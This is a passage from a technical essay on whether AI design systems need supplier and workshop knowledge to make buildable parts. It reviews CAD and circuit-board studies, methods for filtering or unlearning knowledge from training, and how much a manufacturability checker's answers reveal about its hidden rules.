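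The parallel is weaker in what the learner discovers. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how its world works, so it can use that knowledge to infer Alice's preferences. In the flange example, the learner knows roughly what the designer wants and infers what the shop can do. The shop has no preference for 10 mm flanges and might willingly bend shorter ones if it could. The scrap rate that a company accepts is closer to a preference because it reflects a judgment about cost, but it is still very different from the model of human judgment that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

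Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how its world works. Without that assumption, they say, it's hard to tell which features of a room result from human action. Likewise, a learner who doesn't know how metal bends can't tell whether flanges stop at 10 mm because of the metal or because of somebody's tools. A restricted design system would know physics very well, so it would be unusually good at noticing limits that physics doesn't explain.

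## How current AI systems learn to produce buildable designs

Developers train design systems in three main ways, which they often combine. A model can imitate designs and text that people have made, practice against software that checks its work, or learn from a very broad collection of text and then use design tools. Institutional knowledge comes from a different source in each case. Drawings made by people contain catalog sizes and shop limits, as the archive of flanges did. A simulator contains only the rules programmed into it. A general model's training text probably includes catalogs, standards and machinists' advice, and the model can look up more if it has web access.

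### Imitating industrial designs

*IndustryForge-27B* (Deng, Ai and colleagues, 2026) further trains a general model that reads text and images on about 52,000 examples of computer-aided design (CAD). About 17,000 of these pair a description or picture of a part with a program that draws it in CadQuery, a Python-based design tool. Another 30,000 teach the model to write commands for commercial design software such as SolidWorks and Inventor. About 4,000 are questions about engineering drawings, based on typical university exam questions in subjects such as tolerances and machining. Only about 1,000 are CadQuery programs for whole assemblies.

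On single parts, the extra training raised the model's success rate from 7.82% to 77.88%, compared with 72.36% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On the software commands, it raised the rate from 28.33% to 73.33%, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4. Deng and colleagues explain that public examples of these commands are very scarce. The commands are conventions, because the software companies could change them, so here a model that lacks a convention fails at a task that depends on it. However, the task was to operate a particular company's software, and a system that saved its designs in a neutral file format could avoid the commands.

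On assemblies, the trained model succeeded 15.38% of the time, compared with 3.85% for GPT-5.4 and zero for the original model. The two nonzero percentages match four successes and one success out of 26, so the test may have been very small. One task was a bearing housing with a shaft, built with a library of standard parts. GPT-5.4 and the original model failed it because they misplaced the shaft, a geometric mistake unrelated to which bearings are available to buy.

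A design passes these CadQuery tests only if its shape closely matches a reference, so a different part that worked equally well would fail. The scores therefore measure how well a model reproduces existing designs, including any catalog sizes they contain.

### Material choices learned from text

Models that learn mainly from text can still make choices that professionals wouldn't. *MSEval* (2024) is a test built from a survey of people who work in design engineering and materials science. Its questions are deliberately ambiguous, so respondents have to infer some of the requirements. *Safer by Design* (Grandi, 2025) reports that the survey collected more than 10,000 responses. It also reports that language models given the same questions often suggested technically feasible materials, but were strongly biased toward high-performance ones such as titanium and composites, even for products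 that had to be cheap or mass-produced.

With typical handbook strengths and the same safety margin, a titanium flange on the pump bracket would need to be only about 1.1 mm thick and would weigh roughly a quarter less than the 2.31 mm aluminum one. A designer who considers only strength and weight would choose titanium. But the titanium flange would bend further under load, and a purchasing department would probably reject the design because the metal costs far more.

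Grandi warns that models may mislead designers if nothing ties their suggestions to supply, manufacturing methods and cost. This is some of the most relevant evidence for premise 4, the claim that designs become unbuildable without institutional knowledge, because the models' choices were weak on practicality rather than physics. But the models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about the price of titanium, so they may have had the knowledge and failed to use it. A titanium bracket is also still buildable if the customer is willing to pay for it. The models are also old, as the survey paper dates from 2024.

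### Practicing against a physics simulator

In *PhyCAD*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded small language models for designs that carry a load. They started with about 110,000 CadQuery programs. For each part, they used finite element analysis to calculate the stress and displacement when one end was fixed and the other was pulled with a force of 100 kN. They then removed the part's dimensions from its description and asked a model to design a new version that was as light as possible. The limits on stress, displacement and mass were at least 10% above the original part's values, so every task had a solution.

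Each model first imitated about 11,000 of the original programs. It then practiced on about 63,000 further tasks without seeing a solution, producing four designs for each. A checker assigned every design a level *L*:

- 0 if the program did not produce a valid solid
- 1 if the solid had the wrong overall size or lacked required features
- 2 if the geometry was right but the part failed the simulation or broke a physical limit
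- 3 if it met every requirement

The training signal for a design was

*A* = (*L* − *L̄*) + 0.25*r*,

where *L̄* is the average level of the four designs and *r*, between −1 and 1, ranks the design against others at the same level. Designs on different levels differ by at least 1 in the first term, and the second term can make up at most 0.5 of that. A very light part that breaks therefore always scores below a heavier one that holds. This ordering made a large difference. For one model, practice with an ordinary combined reward reduced the share of fully successful designs from 21.76% to 18.80%, while practice with the levels raised it to 39.49%.

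The best model had a success rate of 0.12% before this training, 37.36% after imitation and 58.05% after practice. Two much larger general models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.29% and 15.51%, though neither had practiced on these tasks.

All the parts are made of the same structural steel, and the checker has no information about processes, stock sizes or suppliers. A steel version of the first pump bracket, with its sealed hollow, deep narrow pocket and 5.83 mm holes, could pass every check if it were strong, stiff and light enough. A model might learn to draw 6 mm holes by imitating the original programs, but the physics checks don't reward it for continuing to do so. A developer could add a learned manufacturability checker to the reward (a later section covers these), but that checker would introduce some shop's limits.

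### A working computer from a system that never trained on human boards

Circuit-board design normally starts with a schematic, which shows the components and how they connect. A designer then lays out the board by placing the components and routing copper traces between them. Pearce (2026), in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, names the scarcity of specialized data as one of the main obstacles for AI in this field. The American company Quilter avoids this problem by training its system entirely on data from simulation instead of human layouts, according to its *The First RL Engine for PCB Layout*. The system places a component or routes a trace, then receives feedback on whether the layout satisfies electromagnetic, thermal and manufacturing constraints. Quilter's chief executive told VentureBeat that human boards contain many errors, that companies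 keep the best ones secret, and that a system trained on them could not become better than people.

In 2025 Quilter used the system to lay out a small Linux computer with 843 components on two boards, one for the processor and one for the connectors. Quilter's *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Sierra Circuits built ten of each board and that every pair powered up and ran. Quilter's engineers spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the layouts, compared with the 428 hours professionals had quoted to do the whole job by hand.

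The layout system worked within limits that people had set. Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that the team kept the schematic the chip maker NXP had published for this computer, so human engineers had already chosen the parts. The team also fixed the connector positions and decided which region of the baseboard each group of components would occupy. On the harder processor board, according to Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), the team kept every component in its original position and routed some of the most delicate connections by hand. It matched the boards' layers to Sierra's materials and gave the system the narrowest trace width Sierra could make. Quilter had already built both boards from the original human layout to check the circuit and the parts it had bought.

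As with a press brake's die width, the system needed only the trace limit, not the factory's name. But the limit affected which factories could build the board. The narrowest traces in the human layout of the processor board were about 0.08 mm wide, while Quilter's system needed 0.05 mm traces to complete nearly all the connections. Sierra offers traces that narrow only in its most advanced process, so fewer factories could make the AI's layout than the human one. For the other board, the engineers chose a slightly less complete layout with wider traces because cheaper factories could make it.

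Sierra's review of the two boards raised 58 findings, which are questions from the factory and not necessarily defects.

| Type of finding | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factory capability | 10 | Traces narrower than the standard process allows |
| Documentation | 18 | Electrical specifications that contradicted the layout |
| Assembly | 17 | Solder pads that did not match the component's datasheet |
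| Supply chain | 13 | A USB-C connector that had gone out of stock |

Most of the capability findings came from a misunderstanding. Quilter had ordered the advanced process, but Sierra's reviewers checked the boards against the rules for the standard one. The supply problems, however, required design changes. The replacement USB-C connector needed a different pad pattern, and the insulating material in NXP's design was not available from American suppliers, so the team had to rework the layers around a different material. The team had earlier dropped the Wi-Fi module because it was out of stock.

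Quilter writes that most of the knowledge that resolved the findings "isn't written down anywhere" and that designers learn it over years of working with factories. Quilter sells the layout system, and Sierra's chief revenue officer co-wrote the article, so both companies had an interest in the project looking successful. Even so, the boards are good evidence that a system can learn to lay out circuits without human examples. But people supplied institutional knowledge before the layout began and again when the factory had questions, so the boards don't show whether a system can design without it.

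### General models with design tools

General models can receive conventions in the same way. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026) asked seven of them to design 97 simple parts, such as plates, boxes and L-shaped brackets. The instructions included a short table of hole sizes for standard screws, such as 5.5 mm for an M5 and 6.6 mm for an M6. Software then turned each model's answer into a solid shape, checked it and sent back corrections for up to three more rounds. Four of the models produced a usable shape for 96 of the 97 parts. The researchers didn't test the models without the table, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

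The strongest general models can now design complete electronic devices. *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that Anthropic's model Claude designed. The prototypes worked without changes to their circuits. About a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. The company had begun by training Claude on simpler tasks, such as reading a chip's datasheet to work out which other parts the chip needs. A datasheet combines physics with a manufacturer's decisions about its product, and Claude could draw on both. OpenAI has also presented GPT-6 Astra as able to turn a schematic into a finished board layout, although Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, asks whether this works only under controlled conditions.

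*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on designing parts from written requirements, with web search in the main experiments and without it in some additional tests. Without search, a model can't look up a screw size, but it still has the sizes it learned in training.

### Running code and correct assemblies

*MUSE* (Dong, Li and Wu, 2026) tests general models on 106 designs, including many with several parts that must fit together. For each design, the model receives a detailed specification and writes a CadQuery program in a single attempt. The researchers run the program and check that each part is a valid solid and that no two parts overlap.

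The current version of MUSE then compares the assembly with a reference, treating both as graphs in which each part is a node and each connection is an edge. The F1 score for parts combines the share of drawn parts that belong in the design with the share of required parts that the model drew. If a stool should have a seat and four legs but the model leaves out one leg, these shares are 100% and 80%, and the F1 score is 89%. MUSE scores the connections and their types the same way.

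One type of connection is a mortise and tenon, a peg on one part that fits into a slot in another. To find one, the software looks for opposing flat faces on two parts, at most 3 mm apart, and then for a peg whose four walls match those of a slot. It measures the clearance as the slot's width minus the peg's. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 0.475 mm on the clearances the software could measure. If the peg should be 0.2 mm narrower than the slot, an error of that size makes the joint loose or the peg too big to fit.

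Finally, a vision model judges from drawings whether the design would perform its function. The last column of the table gives the share of designs that passed every check.

| Model | Program runs | Connection types (F1) | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.06% | 74.22% | 57.55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.36% | 48.64% | 34.91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.42% | 33.02% | 23.58% |

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the comparison, wrote a working program for 105 of the 106 designs, but only 61 passed every check. Its successes came from both better programs and better assemblies. 58% of its working programs produced a fully correct design, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5.

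The May 2026 version of MUSE included a score for manufacturability. A vision model judged from drawings whether each design broke the limits of its material and process, which the researchers supplied in tables. GPT-5.5 scored 48.58% on this measure. The current version replaces it with the checks of structure and fit, which software measures directly from the shape. These are more objective, but they leave out much of what a machinist would check. For example, a milling cutter leaves rounded corners inside a slot, so a peg with sharp corners won't go in unless somebody squares the slot or rounds the peg. A design with sharp corners on both would probably pass. The checks also don't cover stock thicknesses, prices or assembly order. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built the reference designs. A newer and larger test, *IndustrialCAD-1400* (2026), likewise mainly checks whether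 industrial assemblies have the requested parts, connections and dimensions.

### The missing comparison

The failures in MUSE are weak evidence for premise 4. The specification gives the model the parts, the connections and the permitted ranges for important dimensions. A model that leaves out a leg or makes a hole too shallow has made a geometric mistake that a supplier's catalog would not have prevented. A perfect score would be equally uninformative, because general models are trained on text about suppliers and their parts.

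None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would compare two systems that differ only in their institutional knowledge. Both systems would receive the same orders, and a workshop would quote for their designs or try to make them. The test would have to separate designs that nobody can make from designs that are merely heavier or more expensive.

De Curtò and colleagues could run a small version of this test by deleting the table of hole sizes from their instructions and counting how many plates still fit their screws. But a general model has almost certainly seen the size of an M5 screw many times in training, so it might do just as well without the table. For a fair comparison, the developers would first have to remove that knowledge from the model.

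## Removing institutional knowledge from training data and models

A developer can remove a subject from a model before, during or after training. Filtering deletes the relevant data before training. Localization confines what the model learns about the subject to certain parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which the developer can delete later. Unlearning alters a trained model to remove what it has learned about the subject.

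Most of the experiments below remove knowledge of biology or medicine, often as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. For a restricted design system, the most useful result is how much the removal damages knowledge of a closely related subject that the developer wants to keep. For example, a fastener catalog lists suppliers' part numbers next to the strength of steel, and a system that lost both would be useless for designing brackets.

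### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. They had another language model list the key terms in 24,453 research papers of the kind they wanted to remove. The strict filter deleted every training document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A more lenient filter passed these documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognize the unwanted subject, and kept those the classifier judged harmless. Even when they used the lenient filter throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

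On one test of the removed knowledge, the strict filter reduced the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the same as random guessing. On a general test of 57 subjects, the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, but only to 44.8% when the researchers used the lenient filter in the last stage of training. However, an average over 57 subjects can hide damage to the few closest to the removed knowledge.

The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a weakness if the aim is to keep dangerous facts from a user who can look them up. It could be an advantage for a design system, because a developer could leave thread tables out of the training data and include the relevant table in each order.

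### Filtering words within documents

If a twenty-page guide to bending sheet metal mentions a supplier in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole guide. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

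The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to determine whether it is medical, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version of the method, medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token. This makes sentences harder to follow, but it prevents the model from learning about medicine by using those tokens as context.

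Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested removing 3% to 50% of the tokens with 521-million-parameter models. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. The largest token-filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but no worse in other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

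With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Design data consist largely of shapes, so an experiment without text may be a closer comparison. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. When tested on predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. Performance on non-viral proteins held up because the models had learned little about them from viral proteins. For some of the removed families, filtering made almost no difference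 to the predictions.

Filtering can also remove knowledge that the developer never marked for deletion. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports from experiments on a model with 11.5 million parameters that filtering can make the model lose a rare grammatical rule even when every example of the rule stays in the data. The model's overall prediction error did not reflect this change. A design system could lose a rarely used bending rule in the same way, although the evidence comes from a very small model.

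### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes, and a model learns from whatever they miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this with selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training treated the articles in three ways:

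- For an article labeled as biology, the whole model reads the text, but training changes only the reserved parameters.
- For an article confidently labeled as something else, the reserved parameters are switched off and training changes the rest.
- For an unlabeled article, training changes all the parameters as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The method still works when some biology articles are unlabeled, because the reserved parameters soon specialize in biology and those articles mostly change them too. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

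Shilov and colleagues also measured how removing biology affected the model's ability to predict text in medicine, chemistry and earth science. A filter that deleted only biology articles made the model worse at these subjects, although all their articles were still in the training data. Selective gradient masking did more damage to them than this filter, but less than a strict filter that deleted these subjects as well. Masking removed more biology than either filter, but it also slowed learning on general topics by the equivalent of about 5% of the computing power.

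*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects, each with its own removable module, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With complete labels, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When half the data had no labels, deletion removed more knowledge than filtering did. An 800-million-parameter model without the modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

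This tolerance could matter for engineering archives, where nobody has marked which dimensions come from a supplier's catalog. But Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. Their score for the material the model should retain also combines web text, code and scientific papers, so it doesn't isolate the damage to the subjects closest to what was removed.

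### Unlearning after training

Unlearning modifies an existing model, which avoids training a new one. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less probable. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used it to remove small sets of Wikipedia passages from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They then tested the model with multiple-choice questions about the removed passages, other passages on the same topic and passages on unrelated topics.

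| Questions about | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed passages | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Unrelated topics | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 points |

The model lost more than a third as much on the related passages as on the target, and almost as much on unrelated topics. Two gentler methods did less damage but also had much less effect on the target. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that the damage may be concentrated in a few kept examples that closely resemble the removed ones, so an average can miss it. For example, a model that unlearned one supplier's fastener catalog might forget how deep a thread has to be, while its average score on engineering questions hardly changed.

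Unlearned knowledge is also fairly easy to restore with further training. Filtering and localization generally last longer, but training the model on the missing material can undo them too. *DETER* (2026) therefore tests whether developers can make a subject harder to learn later by using the unwanted data during training instead of leaving it out.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model can still learn a fact that was removed from its training data if the filter missed fragments of it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents. A model may also infer the fact from documents that never state it, which even a perfect search for direct statements would not prevent.

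Suppose a developer deletes every statement that an M6 screw is 6 mm across. One remaining document says that the screw advances 1 mm per turn, and another says that its thread is cut into a 5 mm hole. By a common workshop rule, the hole's diameter is the screw's diameter minus the advance per turn, so the screw must be 6 mm across. Other documents say that the plain hole a screw passes through is 5.5 mm wide for an M5 and 6.6 mm for an M6. If the M5's hole is 10% wider than the screw, the M6's probably is too, which again gives 6 mm. A filter that judges each document separately would keep all of these, because none of them states the M6's diameter.

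The hints don't have to be this precise. Each diameter in Bossard's table is one of only 80 possible values, so seven independent hints are enough to identify it if each rules out half of the remaining values.

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues showed that language models can combine hints from separate training examples. They trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no single training example gave the answer. Each distance places the city on a circle around a known one, and a few circles are enough to locate it.

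Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) later studied what happens when a fact's only source is removed. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. One set of neurons was active for every article, and each article also had its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Details found in only one article tended to collect in that article's combination, which the researchers could switch off.

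Ghosal and colleagues compared the resulting model with one retrained without the chosen articles. Many facts that had appeared in only one article disappeared from both models, but some remained in both. They call these "inferred facts" and suggest that the models derived them from general knowledge or from a similar article. The test counts a fact as known if the model assigns the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones, so some of the remaining facts may be lucky guesses. Even so, deleting the only document that states a fact doesn't guarantee that a model won't know it.

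*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that if a developer removes all the unwanted data, the finished model carries no information about the removed sample, though it may still have learned the same task from the remaining data. The proof assumes that the remaining data is independent of the removed data. Drawings and catalogs aren't independent, because designers took many of the dimensions in the drawings from the catalogs. A model trained only on the drawings would therefore still carry information about the deleted catalogs.

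### Which engineering data would be easiest to remove

These experiments removed subjects from text and protein data, not engineering drawings, so the following ranking is by analogy. It runs from the easiest kind of data to the hardest.

Company names and part numbers should be the easiest to remove, because they are distinctive strings that often appear in predictable places, such as the corner of a drawing or a parts list. A token filter could replace them with placeholders, but it would also remove some useful information. "Phillips" is a company's name, but it also describes the cross-shaped recess in a screw's head. In the bearing number 6204, the last two digits indicate a 20 mm bore, so a filter that deleted the number would also delete a dimension. Removing names and part numbers would hardly affect buildability for screws, but it would reduce it for memory chips, which are less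 interchangeable, unless the order included a list of approved parts.

Prices and lead times are almost as easy to find, because they usually appear with a currency sign or a number of weeks. The design choices that follow from them are harder to hide. If thousands of brackets are aluminum and only a few are titanium, a model trained on the fact that titanium is stronger for its weight could infer that titanium costs more. Without cost information, the system would probably still produce designs that a shop could make, but some would cost more than the customer would pay and so would not count as buildable. The order could supply current relative costs, which would be more reliable than old prices from training data. The titanium recommendations that Grandi reported suggest that training on text about prices may not be enough anyway.

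Names, prices and lead times are mostly facts about institutions, so if the analogy holds, a developer could remove much of the most worrying kind of institutional knowledge without making the designs much worse.

Standard sizes are much harder to remove. Deleting the published tables would be simple, but the sizes also appear in almost every drawing, where a model can learn them from the geometry. A filter that hid every 6 mm dimension would also hide 6 mm walls unrelated to screws. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but the diameter of an M6 screw, though precise, comes from a very large share.

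A developer could try to disguise the sizes by multiplying all the dimensions in each drawing by a random factor. With a factor of 1.03, a 6 mm hole becomes 6.18 mm. To keep the stresses the same, the developer would also have to multiply every bending moment by 1.03³, or about 1.09. And the disguise would be incomplete, because a 6 mm hole would still be 1.2 times as wide as a 5 mm hole in the same drawing. If the removal did succeed, buildability would suffer badly wherever a part has to fit a bought component, as with the 5.83 mm holes in the first bracket. A table of sizes in the order would largely solve the problem, but it would also return the information that the developer had worked to remove. (A later section describes chemistry software that accepts a new catalog in this way.)

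Tolerances and process thresholds would probably be the hardest to remove without losing something the system needs. A minimum bend radius, for example, depends on both the metal and the scrap rate that a shop accepts. A token filter can keep or delete the number, but it can't remove only the part that reflects the shop's accepted scrap rate. Roland and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap. Filtering out everything that mentions such thresholds would also remove much of the practical physics of bending and cutting, just as the strict Wikipedia filter removed medicine and chemistry along with biology.

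This approach would also harm buildability the most. The pump's shaft might not fit its bearing without tolerances, and the bracket's lip might slip into the die without a minimum flange length. An order could state the die width and the required tolerance, but a system that had never encountered a rule about short flanges might not know how to use the die width unless it could work out the rule from the geometry of bending.

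## Checking buildability through an outside oracle

When a shop's limits are too entangled with the physics of bending to filter out, a developer can try having the design system learn the physics while an outside checker stores the shop's numbers. This checker, called a manufacturability oracle, reports whether, or at what cost, somebody can make a design, without explaining why. For example, if the system proposes a bracket, the oracle returns "no" or "$38" but does not reveal the die widths, stock lists and price tables behind the answer.

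The idea is older than today's AI systems. Giachetti (1997), in *Formation of an Electronics Manufacturing Supply Chain Via Information Models*, proposed describing the process capabilities of electronics suppliers in a separate model. Software would compare a new product's requirements with those capabilities and rank the suppliers. It would also show why each supplier got its rating, which gives away more than an oracle does. (Chip factories' rule files and chemists' synthesis planners, which the next section covers, divide the work in a similar way.)

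An oracle is a possible answer to premise 2 of the earlier argument, that a system must hold information about the limits it designs within. Whether this answer works depends on how much the system can learn from the oracle's replies and how good its designs are when it can rely only on those replies.

### Rules, simulations and quotes

The simplest checker applies a geometric rule. In *AgentsCAD*, George, Keefe and colleagues (2026) check parts for a printer that deposits material in layers. Each layer has to rest on the one below, so downward-facing surfaces that lean more than about 45° from vertical are hard to print. A fixed program finds these surfaces, and a language model then suggests changes, such as turning the part or sloping an edge, but can't alter the program's findings.

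Simulation can catch faults that no simple rule covers, but it can be slow. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an AI agent gets up to 60 quick checks against design rules but only 14 simulations. Each round of one to three simulations takes about 2.5 to 3 hours.

An online manufacturer's automatic quotes can serve as an oracle for what real workshops can build. Xometry (2026) describes a quoting engine trained on production and delivery data from its network of suppliers. It returns an instant price and lead time, which indicate how much effort a design would take to make as well as whether it is feasible.

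### A learned checker for drilled and milled blocks

A neural network can also learn to predict whether a shop could make a part. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles*, Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini (2026) generated 300,000 designs for rectangular blocks, a third with a drilled hole, a third with a milled pocket and a third with both. A program labeled each design using published machining rules and the sizes of tools on sale. It included 20 ways for a hole to fail, 20 for a pocket and 252 for the combination. Half the designs were deliberately close to a limit, where a small change in a dimension or tolerance could reverse the label.

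Deylami and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network to score whether blocks could be manufactured, giving it a table of each block's dimensions and tolerances but no 3D model. This kind of network passes each signal through a learned curve and adds up the results, whereas an ordinary neural network multiplies each signal by a learned weight. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random manufacturable design above a random unmanufacturable one. The AUC was 0.9919 for blocks with holes, 0.9841 for blocks with pockets and 0.9406 for blocks with both, higher than for any of the 14 other methods they tried.

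They then tested the network on a badly designed block with a hole and a pocket. After each prediction, they calculated how much each dimension had raised or lowered the score, and used the results to choose the next change.

| Change to the block | Predicted chance that it is manufacturable | Main remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | Pocket has sharp inside corners |
| Corners rounded to a 2.5 mm radius | 0.022 | Cutter for these corners is too thin for the pocket's depth |
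| Radius increased to 5 mm | 0.132 | Wall beside the pocket is only 1 mm thick |
| Pocket moved to leave a 7 mm wall | 0.130 | Hole is too deep for its diameter |
| Hole shortened from 30 to 20 mm | 0.769 | None found |

The researchers machined the version with the 1 mm wall, which came out badly distorted, and the final version, which had no defects. But the score fell slightly when they corrected the thin wall, so an automated designer that kept only changes that raised the score would have rejected the correction.

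Some of the network's objections reflect available tools or usual practice. Specialized tooling might reach the bottom of the pocket with the 2.5 mm corners. A drill can also make the 5 mm hole 30 mm deep, although that is deeper than recommended.

A rule program produced every label, so a developer could use that program as the oracle and skip the network. The network adds a graded score and a breakdown by dimension, which give a design system more information than a plain verdict.

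### How much an answer reveals

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Suppose a shop's minimum flange length is known to lie between 5 and 25 mm. The system submits a 15 mm flange, and the answer eliminates half the range. It then submits a flange at the midpoint of the remaining range, and repeats. Finding the limit to within 0.1 mm takes eight queries, because seven leave a range of 0.16 mm and eight leave 0.08 mm. In general, the search takes log₂(*R*/*ε*) queries, rounded up, for a range *R* and a precision *ε*. Finding separate limits for 30 kinds of sheet would take 240 queries, or fewer if the system identified kinds that share a die.

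A system that isn't searching for the limit has little reason to submit flanges close to it, so it learns more slowly. If 95% of its designs pass, each answer provides only 0.29 bits of information on average.

Giving the reason for a rejection reveals much more than a pass or fail result. "Flange too short" identifies the rule, and "flange must be at least 10.6 mm" also gives the limit. Suggested corrections can reveal just as much. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers that separate acceptable from unacceptable inputs with a linear rule. If such a checker rejects an input and returns the nearest acceptable one, that single reply can reveal the whole rule.

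For example, suppose a hole may be at most four times as deep as it is wide. A system submits a hole 5 mm wide and 30 mm deep, and the checker returns the nearest acceptable hole, about 7.35 mm wide and 29.41 mm deep. This hole is exactly on the limit. On a plot of depth against width, the correction runs at right angles to the limit because that is the shortest way to reach it. The hole became 2.35 mm wider and 0.59 mm shallower, and the ratio of these changes, four to one, gives the slope of the limit.

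The result depends on how the checker measures distance. Otto and colleagues show that if it adds up the changes in each dimension, *p* + 1 replies are enough to recover a rule with *p* dimensions exactly. With plain verdicts, a system can only approximate the rule, though the number of queries grows slowly with the precision it needs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies similar attacks on decision trees, which, like many workshop rules, apply a series of thresholds to single quantities.

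Graded scores also leak information about the model that produces them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes earlier research showing that the confidence values returned by online services were enough to copy linear models and decision trees efficiently.

A price between $5 and $50, given to the cent, has 4,501 possible values and so carries at most 12.1 bits. Comparing prices provides more information. If SendCutSend charges a fixed amount per order plus a constant amount per piece, its quotes for the small steel part ($38.04 for one, $9.80 each for a hundred) imply charges of $28.53 per order and $9.51 per piece. Xometry gives instant prices even when customers specify the exact machining approach, so a system could compare the cost of two approaches for the same part.

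Market prices can also carry information about people. According to Xometry's announcement, its pricing model uses the part's geometry and the customer's history to build a "price-response function" for every quote, which in effect estimates how likely the customer is to order at each price. A design system that saw many of these quotes could learn something about buyers, which is closer to the human models that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out. An oracle that returned estimated machine time and material cost would avoid this.

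### Asking during training or only at use

If a developer trains a system by rewarding designs that pass the oracle, the oracle's rules can end up in the system's weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a common form of reward-based training provides roughly one bit per attempt. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits. Training on text provides far more, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why reward-based training works anyway. But 320,000 bits is more than enough for a workshop's rules, such as the list of 20 thread diameters, which takes about 126 bits.

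Cui and colleagues trained their models with a physics checker, then had them design parts without it. Success rates rose, which shows that the feedback had changed the weights. However, each design request stated the limits on stress, displacement and mass, so the models were learning to meet known limits rather than discover hidden ones. Ballegeer and Benoit's collision networks are better evidence that training can reveal hidden limits to a model, because they learned something about one punch and die from yes-or-no labels.

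A developer can avoid this by connecting the oracle only after training. The weights then stay fixed while the system works on an order. The system may still work out the minimum flange length, but the developer can delete the record when the order is finished. This protection fails if the developer later trains a new version on saved records.

Using feedback only at this stage takes time, because the system starts over with every order. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), a language model revised its designs using simulations and other checks. Longer runs raised the average share of requirements met from 38.8% to 60.5%, but also raised the average time per design from 10 to 68 minutes. Even in the longer runs, only 9 of 50 designs met every requirement.

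The defender of premise 2 is right that a system can end up storing the catalog's information, particularly if the oracle is used in training. If the system queries the oracle only when it is in use, it holds some of that information temporarily, and the developer decides whether to keep it.

### Several faults and one verdict

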